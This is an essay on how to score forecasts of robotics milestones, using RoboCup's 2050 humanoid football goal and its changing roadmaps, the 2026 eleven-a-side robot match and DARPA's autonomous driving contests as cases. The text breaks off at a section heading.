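# Robotics Grand Challenges and the Forecasting of Embodied AI

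## Robotics milestones and how a forecast is scored

Robotics grand challenges are hard, publicly declared goals meant to steer research on robots, sometimes with a date or a prize attached. One of the best known, RoboCup's goal of building robots that can beat the human world champions at football by 2050, goes back to 1997. In May of that year, IBM's chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to IBM's history page, *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. In August, RoboCup held the first official games of its robot football tournament in Nagoya, Japan. RoboCup counts more than 40 teams that year, including teams that played only in simulation, and over 5,000 spectators. Kids Web Japan's *Soccer Tournament for Robots* (1997) describes games that often stopped because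 robots had bumped into the walls or lost sight of the ball.

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, in a lecture that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. This took forty years. Dated goals for robots can be used to study forecasts of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle, but counting hits and misses first requires a careful definition of a hit.

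### Five kinds of statement

People who complain that roboticists always miss their dates tend to lump together statements that were never meant to do the same job.

RoboCup's goal for 2050 is an aspiration. RoboCup (1997) justified it by the research it would provoke, and named search-and-rescue robots and office robots among the possible by-products. The founders had carried out a feasibility study, so some prediction was involved. But the project could have succeeded by their own standard even if 2050 passes without a win, so a miss would be weak evidence about anyone's forecasting skill.

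A roadmap divides the distance to a goal into dated steps, which lets outsiders check progress decades before the final date. In July 2026, for example, two full teams of humanoid robots played an 11-a-side match for the first time, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). That match completed a step, but the goal has not been reached. When a step is late, either the work is slow or the step was never on the best route, in which case the final date may still be met.

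The organiser of a prize publishes a pass mark, such as a course, a time limit or a list of tasks, and pays whoever meets it. The organiser does not have to believe that anyone will. An unclaimed prize therefore gives almost no information about forecasting, though it is solid evidence about the state of the art, since it shows that no entrant could do the task on that day under those rules.

Of the five, only a probability forecast includes its own allowance for error. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected such forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve through them. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 70%, but over many forecasts, events given 70% should happen about seven times in ten. The Brier score, a common way to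 score forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores 0.49 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09.

Company promises are the hardest to interpret, because they are addressed to customers and investors and the law gives companies considerable leeway. Shareholders sued Tesla over statements that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made in 2017 about its ability to produce 5,000 cars a week. *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021), a note by the law firm Davis Polk, explains that US securities law protects even aspirational claims about the future if meaningful cautionary language accompanies them. The suit failed even though factory staff had suggested to Musk that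 the goal was unreasonable. A judge also dismissed a suit over Tesla's driver-assistance systems, finding most of the challenged comments protected, too general, or not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). A promised date therefore need not be anyone's best estimate, and a missed one may reflect a shortage of parts, weak demand or salesmanship, as well as technology that proved harder than expected.

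### From demonstration to wide use

The date of a milestone also depends on whether it refers to demonstration, feasibility, deployment or wide use. A demonstration means that a robot has done the task at least once under conditions its makers chose. Feasibility concerns what could be done. Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Deployment means routine paid or operational use outside the laboratory. Wide use comes later still and needs a threshold, such as adoption by 30% of potential users.

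A milestone can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it, and laboratories may never choose to build the system, so feasibility is hard to observe. Another survey of machine learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public". Anyone can check that, but it also depends on what laboratories choose to do and publish. People who agree completely about the technology could therefore give different dates under the two wordings.

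Whether a forecast about laundry-folding robots is scored as correct can depend on which items count as laundry. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rates robots task by task on a five-stage scale from early research to production deployment. One company's robot had folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. For the full range of basic clothing, however, the paper places robots only at the middle stage, "validated in lab". A forecast that robots would fold laundry commercially by 2026 is therefore correct if towels are enough, but not if the robots must also fold shirts and trousers.

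In October 2026, Tesla announced that it had begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, at its factory in Fremont, California. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, a report for the Chinese site Huxiu, 易 (2026) pointed out that Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or sales, and that Musk expected deliveries to other companies only around the end of 2027. A forecast that production would begin by 2026 would therefore be scored as correct, but a forecast that Tesla would be supplying customers by then would not.

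### Who is in control, and what the robot does

A milestone's value also depends partly on autonomy, which means sensing, deciding and acting without a person controlling the robot. Rivière and Denain apply this test strictly enough to exclude most industrial robots now in use, because those robots follow scripts or take commands from an operator. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can make the robot look autonomous in a video when it is not.

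A robot trained through teleoperation can still perform a task autonomously. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot then does the task alone. Rivière and Denain mention partly autonomous cleaning robots that work eight-hour shifts but still need teleoperation in many unusual situations. A score for such robots should include how often a person stepped in.

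The other distinction separates locomotion, which is moving the whole body, from manipulation, which is handling objects. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, Rivière and Denain observe, while the same error in reaching for a glass means failure. Manipulation also involves contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over to it less well. Progress in one is therefore poor evidence of progress in the other, and a forecast about "humanoid robots" that does not specify which it means has left out the main thing. (That machines struggle with movement and perception, which people find easy, while often doing well at formal reasoning, is known as Moravec's paradox.)

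### The overrun ratio

To compare a two-year promise with a fifty-year goal one needs a common unit. The overrun ratio is the time that a milestone took divided by the time forecast for it:

overrun ratio = (year reached − year of forecast) ÷ (year forecast − year of forecast)

A value of 1 is exactly on time and anything above 1 is late. Simon and Newell's chess prediction scores 40 ÷ 10 = 4.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory forecasts in 2010 that by 2015 a robot will be able to empty a dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen. The forecast horizon is five years, and the scorer evaluates it in 2026.

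| Sense of the milestone | Year reached | Years taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, in the judgment of a panel | 2014 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Demonstration | 2016 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Deployment | 2022 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Wide use | not by 2026 | more than 16 | above 3.2 |

The same sentence from 2010 can therefore be scored as early, slightly late, very late or still unresolved. Some scorers allow a margin. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes an earlier study that called a forecast successful if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year, that is, a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. The first two rows pass under that rule.

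The same delay raises the ratio more for a short forecast than for a long one. A one-year promise that takes three years scores 3, while a twenty-year forecast that is also two years late scores 1.1, so short promises dominate any list of the worst scores. For a probability forecast, the natural date to use is the year by which the milestone is given a 50% chance of happening. A well-calibrated forecaster should then be late about half the time. Their average ratio can still be above 1, because a milestone can be early by no more than the forecast's length but late by any amount.

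Kott and Perconti's work shows how much the choice of rule matters. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, made around the 1990s, and asked ten senior army scientists to grade them. A technology passed if it had qualified in tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use. Kott and Perconti avoided fielding as the standard, reasoning that armies often wait for a war before they buy. The same forecasts had an average accuracy of 0.76 with partial credit, 0.81 when every forecast at least half true counted as correct, and 0.89 when it was enough to have named a promising line of research.

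Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems scored an average of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious. Robots belong to both groups, so the gap is at most a hint that their physical side is harder to predict.

### Goals that are still open

Many robot goals have no result yet, but they should still be included. By 2026, 29 of the 53 years allowed for RoboCup's goal had passed, so we know only that its ratio will exceed 29 ÷ 53, or 0.55, and the goal could still be met early. A goal that has missed its date is more informative, because its ratio is already above 1 and rises every year it remains unmet.

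Suppose that in 2016 five groups each announced a goal for 2021. Three succeeded, after four, six and eight years, so their ratios of actual to forecast time were 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The other two were still trying in 2026, so their ratios are above 2. Averaging only the finished goals gives 1.2, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Counting the open goals as 2 raises the average to 1.52, which is still a minimum. The median is safer to report because it is 1.6 no matter when, or whether, the open goals are met.

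Statisticians call this right-censoring, and medical researchers have dealt with it for a long time. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 patients in a setup where observation ends before the event in roughly 31% of cases. The true median time to the event was 25. Excluding the unfinished cases gave an estimate of 22.06, while the standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gave 25.09. At each event time, the estimator calculates the share of still-open cases that got past that time, and it multiplies these shares together. An unfinished case is included until its observation ends.

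Cancelled projects need separate treatment. If a company shuts down its robot programme, that company's promise can no longer come true, much as a patient who has died cannot relapse. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which treating deaths as mere gaps in observation put the five-year chance of relapse at 0.515, when the proper figure was 0.316. Listing dead projects as merely delayed would flatter robotics in the same way. (A goal for the whole field, such as RoboCup's, survives the loss of any one team.)

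Looking only at failed predictions can make forecasters seem more optimistic about timing than they were. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes hypothetical forecasters who divide their predictions between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. Of the predictions made in 1995, only the ten-year ones could have failed by 2010, so a critic who looked only at the failures in 2010 would conclude that everyone had expected quick results.

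### Vague wording, moved goals and famous cases

Some forecasts are hard to score because their wording is unclear. Kott and Perconti published nine scores for a forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Seven were the full score of 1, one was 0.7 and one was 0.3. For an unmanned tank, gun or mortar, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. The scorers were experts with decades of experience judging the same outcomes, but they had to guess what the forecaster had meant. Even when a milestone is precise, the forecast can depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task. The answer was 17 years away when they asked for the year, but 34 years away when they gave fixed years and asked for probabilities.

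Developers also revise their goals after announcing them. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) covers a typical revision. A new date is a new forecast, and the old forecast should still be timed until the goal is met. If a company promises delivery "next year" six years in a row and keeps only the last promise, its ratio of actual to predicted time is 1 for that promise but 6 for the first.

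Scorers can also change what a forecast is held to. Kott and Perconti rewrote hedged predictions, such as "possible, if research succeeds", as flat statements, which made them gradable but held the forecasters to firmer claims than they had written. Forecasters can also regrade their own predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again. For chess, his assessment is defensible if the standard is having picked a promising line of research, but not if it is the ten-year deadline.

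That prediction is also famous, which is a reason to be wary of it. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* used well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident. In the thread *Isn’t this article highly susceptible to hindsight bias?*, a reader objected that a cautious group of experts in the 1960s would never have become famous. The reply granted this but pointed out that conference polls, which don't select for fame, also seem to show overconfidence. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this kind of selection shifts the median public prediction of human-level AI earlier by less than a decade. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that polls of specialists are biased too, because people who think a problem can be solved are more likely to work on it.

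Scoring announced goals misses the technologies that nobody announced. Kott and Perconti left these out of their study and called the omission a profound limitation. They consider failing to foresee a technology as serious an error as forecasting one that does not appear, and warn that a country that overlooks a critical weapon may be surprised by an adversary that has it.

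## RoboCup's 2050 football goal and its dated steps

The year 2050 is shorthand for "the middle of the 21st century", the date RoboCup's founders gave. *RoboCup 2014 Humanoid League*, a history of the tournament for human-shaped robots, quotes the rest of their goal, which is for "a team of fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" to beat "the winner of the most recent World Cup" under FIFA's official rules. Taken literally, this excludes remote control and wheels, and it requires eleven players a side, a full-size pitch and two 45-minute halves. The robots would need to win only once, so they would not have to be better than the champions on average.

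Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese AI researcher, and the other founders based their horizon of about 50 years on two earlier feats. They counted 50 years from the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to the Moon landing, and 50 from the first digital computers to Deep Blue. The dates for computers fit well enough, but 1903 to 1969 is 66 years. Stretching RoboCup's 53 years in the same proportion would put the win in about 2067. A bigger weakness is that the comparison includes only successes and leaves out ambitious projects that had made no real progress after 50 years. It therefore makes the horizon plausible but doesn't show how likely RoboCup is to meet it.

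### From penalty kicks to a roadmap

RoboCup's early tournaments had no humanoid league. The first humanoid competition took place in 2002 in Fukuoka, Japan, and RoboCup describes it as a set of very limited challenges. RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) traces the league's progress from penalty shoot-outs and technical challenges to regular matches, which began in 2006 for the smallest robots (KidSize), in 2010 for TeenSize and only in 2017 for AdultSize. KidSize matches started with two robots a side on a field of 4.5 by 3 metres. By 2014 they had four a side on a field of 9 by 6 metres, less than a tenth as long as a World Cup pitch.

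In 2013 RoboCup's trustees complained that the Humanoid League's progress was only incremental. At that rate the 2050 goal looked out of reach. The league's technical committee responded with a timetable, the *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014), which labels 2014 as the last year of "incremental" changes and then schedules a large jump every five years. The table compares the plan with the regular matches the league later played.

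| Year | Minimum robot height | Field length | Players a side | Minutes per half | Planned opponents | What the league played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 | Robots | No in-person tournament; the rules provided for KidSize 4 a side on 9 m and AdultSize 2 a side on 14 m |
| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 | Robots | AdultSize 3 a side on 14 m |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 | Amateur humans | Not yet due |
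| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 | Junior champion teams | Not yet due |
| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 | Humans in every game | Not yet due |

Each step also had technical challenges. The robots were to run by 2020 and to jump and head the ball by 2025. The committee wanted them to score against a human goalkeeper and outrun the president of RoboCup by 2030, and to outrun an Olympic champion by 2040. The plan reached full FIFA conditions in 2040, which left ten years to progress from playing against people to beating the best human players.

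Several of the changes that needed only a committee decision came on time. Artificial turf, white goals and a white ball all arrived in 2015 as planned, ending most of the colour coding that had helped the robots' cameras. The changes that needed better robots, more space or more money did not come on time. The plan for 2020 was to double the length of the field and merge all robot sizes into one class with a minimum height of 60 cm, but the fields stayed small, the classes stayed separate, and the robots could not run.

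The plan had failed before the pandemic stopped the in-person tournaments of 2020 and 2021. In 2019 the committee considered it unrealistic to abolish KidSize in 2020, because that class was still attracting more applications than the two larger ones together. TeenSize robots were also getting smaller. According to RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2020 to 2050* (2020), five teams in that class had robots taller than 90 cm in 2017, one in 2018, and none in 2019. Teams had good reasons to keep their robots small. They needed several robots to play at all, and a small robot could fall over and get up by itself, which the committee considered too much to require of AdultSize robots.

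### Performance triggers instead of dates

In 2019 the committee proposed replacing the timetable with a different kind of roadmap, which it updated in 2022 but still marked as a draft. It gave three reasons: breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule, drive research more than steady development does; some of the planned changes had turned out to be hard to carry out; and the old plan had never made clear which research problem underlay each missing skill.

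Under the new scheme, the field grows when the robots have outgrown it. They must be able to cross the current field in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. On a field 65 metres long, that means:

required speed = 65 m ÷ 20 s = 3.25 m/s

required kick = 65 m ÷ 2 = 32.5 m

Robots that can do both move on to a full-size pitch of 105 by 70 metres. All the steps for AdultSize robots follow from the same two divisions.

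| Current field | Speed needed | Kick needed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 9 m | 0.7 m/s | 7 m | 3 a side on 21 × 14 m |
| 21 × 14 m | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m | 4 a side on 32 × 21 m |
| 32 × 21 m | 1.6 m/s | 16 m | 6 a side on 43 × 32 m |
| 43 × 32 m | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m | 8 a side on 65 × 43 m |
| 65 × 43 m | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m | 11 a side on 105 × 70 m |

Smaller robots have a shorter series of steps, which reaches eleven a side on a field of only 32 by 21 metres. At least three teams have to meet the conditions, including the one for speed, to trigger a change. Speed is measured as the greatest distance a robot covers in any five seconds of a game, so laboratory sprints do not count. The organisers must also announce a new field size two years ahead, to give teams and host cities time to prepare.

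The committee treated match length in the same way. Several teams relied on picking up and resetting their robots every few minutes, so the draft includes a measure called the "Don't Mess Up Period", which is how long a robot plays without human help. Halves may grow from 10 to 15 minutes once robots average more than five minutes without help, and from 30 to 45 minutes once they average more than 15, which is half the current length in each case.

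These thresholds are for admission to the next field, and they are far below what beating the world champions would take. The last one, 3.25 m/s, is 11.7 km/h, a jogging pace. The footballing robots of 2026 were well below it. *Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) gave a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, for the robots of B-Human, a Bremen team that has won the world title many times. That is above the 1.05 m/s needed to move up from a 21-metre field but below the 1.6 m/s needed to move up from a 32-metre one, and it would have to more than double for the full-size pitch. Humanoid robots built for road running are much faster and have beaten the human half-marathon record, but they do not have to find, reach and kick a ball.

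Kicking has come further. Röfer and colleagues reported kicks of up to 10 m/s. At that speed a ball can fly only about 10 metres, though one kicked along the ground may roll further. Five months later, People's Daily's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会开幕在即，记者走进“冰丝带”探班 机器人踢足球，有啥新长进* (2026) described a newer robot, the Booster T2, shooting at 100 km/h in training, almost three times as fast. Its manufacturer mentioned 130 km/h in tests. Power no longer looks like the obstacle, although both speeds are from practice and the league's rule concerns distances in games.

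The roadmap has no dates, so teams can't fall behind schedule. This is fairer to them but gives outsiders no dates to check progress against. The notice periods partly make up for this by setting a minimum timetable. Four more enlargements would take the field from about 21 metres to full size. If the league waits for each one before announcing the next, all four will take at least eight years, even if the robots always qualify immediately. A 2026 start would mean a full-size pitch in 2034 at the earliest, which still leaves time for the 2050 goal. The league may also skip steps or write new ones. It has since merged with another league, and in AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi explains that the merged league is free to draw up its own roadmap.

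### Robots off the shelf

Two old problems still held the league back in 2024. A human handler walked behind each AdultSize robot to catch it if it fell, and weak motors limited the robots' speed and force.

Both had eased by the 2025 tournament in Salvador, Brazil. Rossi told AIhub that AdultSize teams now fielded three robots instead of two and no longer needed a handler for each. Rossi also played in a match between people and the champion robots, which the people "naturally" won, though Rossi found the robots surprisingly fast. The 2014 roadmap had planned games against amateurs for 2030 and suggested the technical committee as opponents. The 2025 match came five years early, but the planned games were meant to be competitive, and nothing in Rossi's account suggests that the result was in doubt.

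Much of the change came from outside the league. Booster Robotics, a company in Beijing, had begun to sell humanoid robots that could walk fast, fall without breaking and get up again. The team from HTWK Leipzig, a German university of applied sciences, received its first Booster robots in April 2025. In July it won the KidSize final 11–0 with them (HTWK Leipzig, 2025). The university's second team entered a different league with the Nao robots it had used for years and lost in the quarter-finals.

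In 2026 most of the other teams used Booster robots too. Liu and Wei (2026), in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, counted 38 teams with Booster robots, up from five the year before. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026) reports that 59 teams competed in the humanoid leagues and that Booster users won all three size divisions. The division for the largest robots grew from four teams to 22, which Irving (2026), in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*, attributes to the arrival of an off-the-shelf robot.

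Every team had spent much of its time building a robot body from scratch, and a team that buys one can spend that time on software. Jens Wagner, the professor who supervises the Leipzig team, said that a few months with the new robots had brought progress equal to "several years' worth of work", according to HTWK Leipzig's *Robot football* (2026). Wagner is a partner of the manufacturer, so he is not neutral, but the results are consistent with his claim.

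The way robots learn to move changed at the same time. B-Human replaced all its walking, kicking and standing-up motions with ones learned by reinforcement learning, which here meant trial and error in simulation. DFKI, a German AI research centre and one of B-Human's parent institutions, reports in *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) that every team in the middle division used motions trained this way. Many teams took theirs from the manufacturer, but B-Human trained its own. It won all eight of its games in that division on the same robots as its opponents, scoring an average of 9.2 goals and conceding 0.4. DFKI credits the team's own motions with a decisive advantage, but B-Human also had long experience of passing play, so the motions may not explain the whole margin.

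The remaining mistakes were often errors of judgement. UT Austin Villa, from the University of Texas, finished fourth of 22 in the large division. Irving says its robots kept trying to pass from free kicks when they had no teammate on the field, and its striker took so long to line up shots that defenders had time to block them. The field was larger than the team's own, which exposed weaknesses in how the robots located themselves and made the ball harder to find.

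In its 2022 draft, the committee called eleven robots per team too expensive and doubted that robots with stiff gearboxes would ever run, because the shock of landing would damage them. Three or four years later, teams could buy robots that eased much of the problem. Neither roadmap had a step for this. Progress in the league was slow while it depended on student teams building robots, and it sped up when a company that was also aiming at other markets built them. The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the years to come, since part of it came from a one-time switch from home-made to factory-made robots. Rossi also warned that committing to one standard robot could limit progress, because today's best machine may be out of date in a year or two.

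### Eleven a side in Incheon

On 5 July 2026, after the official competition in Incheon, South Korea, B-Human and the Leipzig team played the first match between two full teams of eleven humanoid robots. B-Human won 4–0. RoboCup called it a "full 11 vs. 11 full-sized soccer game". The 2014 roadmap had planned eleven players for 2040, so the match looks fourteen years early. It came 12 years after the roadmap instead of 26, which gives an overrun ratio of 0.46.

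That score covers only the number of players, and the 2040 step had several other parts. Both teams used Booster robots, which Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026) identifies as the K1, about 95 cm tall and 19.5 kg. They are tall enough for the roadmap's 2025 step but five centimetres short of the 2030 step and far below the 140 cm set for 2040, so "full-sized" can describe only the teams.

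The size of the field is less clear. RoboCup's announcement mentions "a real field" without giving its dimensions. DFKI describes it only as significantly larger than the usual one, and Electronics For You as scaled to the robots rather than to FIFA's standard. B-Human's *At a Glance* gives the area of the team's regular fields as 54 to 126 square metres, the largest measuring 14 by 9 metres. A field twice as long would be 28 metres, still short of the 30 metres planned for 2025. Without a measurement, nobody can say which step the field met, but it was shorter than the 90-metre minimum for 2040.

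DFKI also reports that the match lasted only one half. Electronics For You says this half lasted 45 minutes, which would match FIFA's rules and the roadmap's figure for 2040. But the article mistakenly gives this match's score as that of the official final, which B-Human won 6–0, so its details need confirmation. Regular halves in the league have been far shorter, so if the 45-minute figure is right, the robots' endurance was the most impressive part of the afternoon.

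It is also uncertain how much human help the robots had. RoboCup calls them autonomous, the league's rules as B-Human describes them forbid team members to intervene during a game, and Electronics For You reports that there was no intervention. But none of these sources gives a count of how often someone carried off a fallen or confused robot, which is what the Don't Mess Up Period would measure. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) calls the match a "demonstration game", and the organisers may have applied the usual rules more loosely than in a final.

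The match therefore met the 2025 target for height, the 2040 target for number of players, and possibly the 2040 target for the length of a half. No people played, so it met none of the later targets for opponents. It is closer to the 2022 draft, in which small robots play eleven a side on a 32 by 21 metre field long before tall robots do so on a full pitch. The match counts only as a demonstration.

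The match still tested coordination. B-Human had to write a separate strategy for it. The team also needed a faster way to assign positions, because its old method could not place ten outfield players in real time. The number of possible assignments rises from 24 with four players to 3,628,800 with ten. The match also depended on the switch to a common robot. HTWK Leipzig had travelled to Korea with four Booster robots, so at least seven of its eleven players must have come from elsewhere. Lending robots on that scale would have been impossible when every team built its own. Borrowing a factory-made robot still takes some work. UT Austin Villa needed much of two days to adapt its software to one that had different cameras and firmware.

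Regular matches are a better guide to what the league can do routinely, and most of them in 2026 were three a side. That season's rules, set out in the Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2*, allowed teams of three to five players in the middle and large divisions and up to seven in the small one. The rules also allowed a field of up to 22 by 14 metres for large robots, but the league's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) said a field that size was unlikely to be used in Incheon.

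DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that fields of that size were used a few weeks later in Beijing, at a regional RoboCup event and the World Humanoid Robot Games, which were held together in August. The 2014 roadmap had planned a 20-metre field for 2020, six years ahead, but it took twelve years, an overrun ratio of 2. The rest of the 2020 step was still incomplete. Wei's *机器人运动会探营｜世界杯后，轮到机器人在绿茵场上“较劲”了* (2026) reports that the main competitions at the World Humanoid Robot Games were five a side with 15-minute halves, rather than the planned six a side and 20 minutes. Regular play was therefore at least six years behind the league's timetable, although the league staged a match that same summer that looked fourteen years ahead of it.

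### What would count as a fair match

The goal requires the robots to obey FIFA's rules, which were written for human players. The rules don't limit a player's height or the force of a shot, because the human body already limits both. Peter Stone, one of the two professors who lead UT Austin Villa, discussed the problem with Michael Quinlan and Todd Hester in *Can Robots Play Soccer?*, a chapter in a 2010 book on football and philosophy. The league's 2022 draft cites the chapter when it acknowledges that changes to the rules are "inevitable", at the very least to restrict the robots' size.

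Size is the easiest part, since the large division already limits robots to 190 cm and 80 kg, roughly the build of an adult player. For some time, the league has also barred active sensors, such as those that measure distance with laser light, so robots find their way mainly with cameras, as people do with their eyes.

Communication is harder to equalise. Under the 2026 rules, a team's robots could exchange 12,000 short messages by radio in a game, or ten a second over 20 minutes of play. Human players have to shout, point or look up. Receiving teammates' exact positions several times a second gives a robot an advantage unrelated to football skill. Making robots understand shouts and gestures instead would add another research problem. Rossi expects that humanoid football will eventually have to include spoken and unspoken communication with teammates, coaches and referees.

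The most important choice is whether the rules limit the robots' strength and speed. Without limits, robots that can repeatedly shoot at 130 km/h and change batteries instead of tiring might beat the world champions while reading the game much less well. Most spectators would probably see this as they would a motorcycle beating a sprinter. Strict limits would make the match a test of perception, judgement and teamwork, which is closer to what the founders wanted to study, but could delay a win by many years. A forecast for 2050 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the limits. The rule-makers could also make a win come earlier or later without any change in the technology.

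Safety also conflicts with performance. Footballers collide constantly, and the 2022 draft warned that rigid robots with conventional motors cannot share a pitch safely with people. The Next Web notes that robots with very hard kicks have already injured bystanders at other events. The league has required an emergency stop button since 2019 as a first step, and researchers are working on softer materials and joints that give way, which may well make the robots slower. The champions would also have to agree to play, and a club that has paid a large sum for a striker might refuse permission, so RoboCup could miss its goal however good the robots are.

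Games against weaker opponents could settle some of these questions earlier. The league plans to merge its divisions into two, one for robots that could play with children up to age ten and one for robots that could face teenagers and adults. A regular series against children's or amateur teams would give forecasters a record of results against people under fixed rules, which neither roadmap has supplied so far.

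### Kitano's other goal for 2050

Kitano later proposed a second challenge for 2050, the Nobel Turing Challenge. It calls for an AI system that can do research at the highest level, largely autonomously, and make discoveries that might deserve a Nobel Prize. "Turing" refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether people can tell them from a human. In this challenge, the system's work should be indistinguishable in quality from that of the best scientists.

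Both goals take the best people in a famous field as their standard, and both are meant to be worth pursuing for what researchers learn on the way. But success is much easier to judge in football. A match ends with a clear result, whereas experts have to judge the importance of a discovery, and Nobel committees often wait decades before they do so. A system could therefore meet the scientific goal in 2050 without anyone being able to confirm it until the 2070s. It might also be unclear how much credit the system deserved, since people would presumably have chosen some of the questions and checked some of the answers.

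The physical demands differ even more. Software can do some science on its own, as AI's recent results in mathematics show. Experimental science needs laboratory equipment, but people can arrange a laboratory to suit its machines, and a robot that drops a test tube can repeat the experiment later. A football robot has to act within a fraction of a second while eleven opponents try to stop it.

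## DARPA's driving contests and the years to driverless taxis

In October 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006), the Pentagon's research agency, quotes the wording in a report to Congress. The act calls for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a tank steered by a soldier a mile away would have counted. Later accounts can be looser, such as one from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, which describes the goal as 30% of all Army vehicles having no driver.

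The Army missed the target by a wide margin. It had put more than $730 million into ground robots for two wars, according to U.S. Army briefing slides, but the permanent programmes it was then funding were for bomb disposal and engineering rather than combat. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, calls the target "pretty aggressive" in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* and says it proved too expensive and technically difficult. In *US Military Lags in Push for Robotic Ground Vehicles*, Markoff also blames restrictions on government spending.

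The Army later planned light, medium and heavy robotic vehicles to scout for crewed ones and guard their flanks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* explains that soldiers riding in other vehicles would control them, and that the Army only hoped for more autonomy later. The 15-year goal was still unmet in 2026, after 26 years, so its overrun ratio is above 26 ÷ 15, or 1.7. This delay is weaker evidence about autonomy than it looks, because remote control is old technology. An unmanned vehicle that needs an operator in the next vehicle keeps a soldier out of danger but doesn't free one for other work, so the Army had less reason to buy it.

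### Two races across the desert

DARPA tried to speed up progress with prizes. Its contests required much more than the act did, because the vehicles had to drive themselves with nobody on board and no remote control.

| Contest | Course | Time limit | First prize | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 10 hours | $1 million | 15 | None |
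| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 10 hours | $2 million | 23 | 5, of which 4 were in time |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a disused air base | 6 hours | $2 million | 11 | 6 |

The 2004 race ran from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. *DARPA Grand Challenge*, a paper on how the organisers monitored the event, puts the longest distance any vehicle covered at 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course. The vehicle that went that far, from Carnegie Mellon University, took a hairpin turn too fast. Another hit a fence, one went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and several never moved.

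Nineteen months later, Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes. The course's speed limits made the fastest possible time about six hours, so Stanley lost less than an hour by driving below them. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles and one from Louisiana also finished within the time limit. A fifth vehicle, a large truck, finished the next day, averaging 10.2 mph over about 13 hours. Most accounts count it as a finisher, although it exceeded the time limit.

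The typical entrant did much worse than the winners. The median distance in DARPA's results was 26 miles, a fifth of the course, even after the agency had cut 195 applicants to 23. Most of the country's best teams still could not complete the course, though an observer who looked only at the winners would have thought the problem nearly solved.

### What changed in nineteen months

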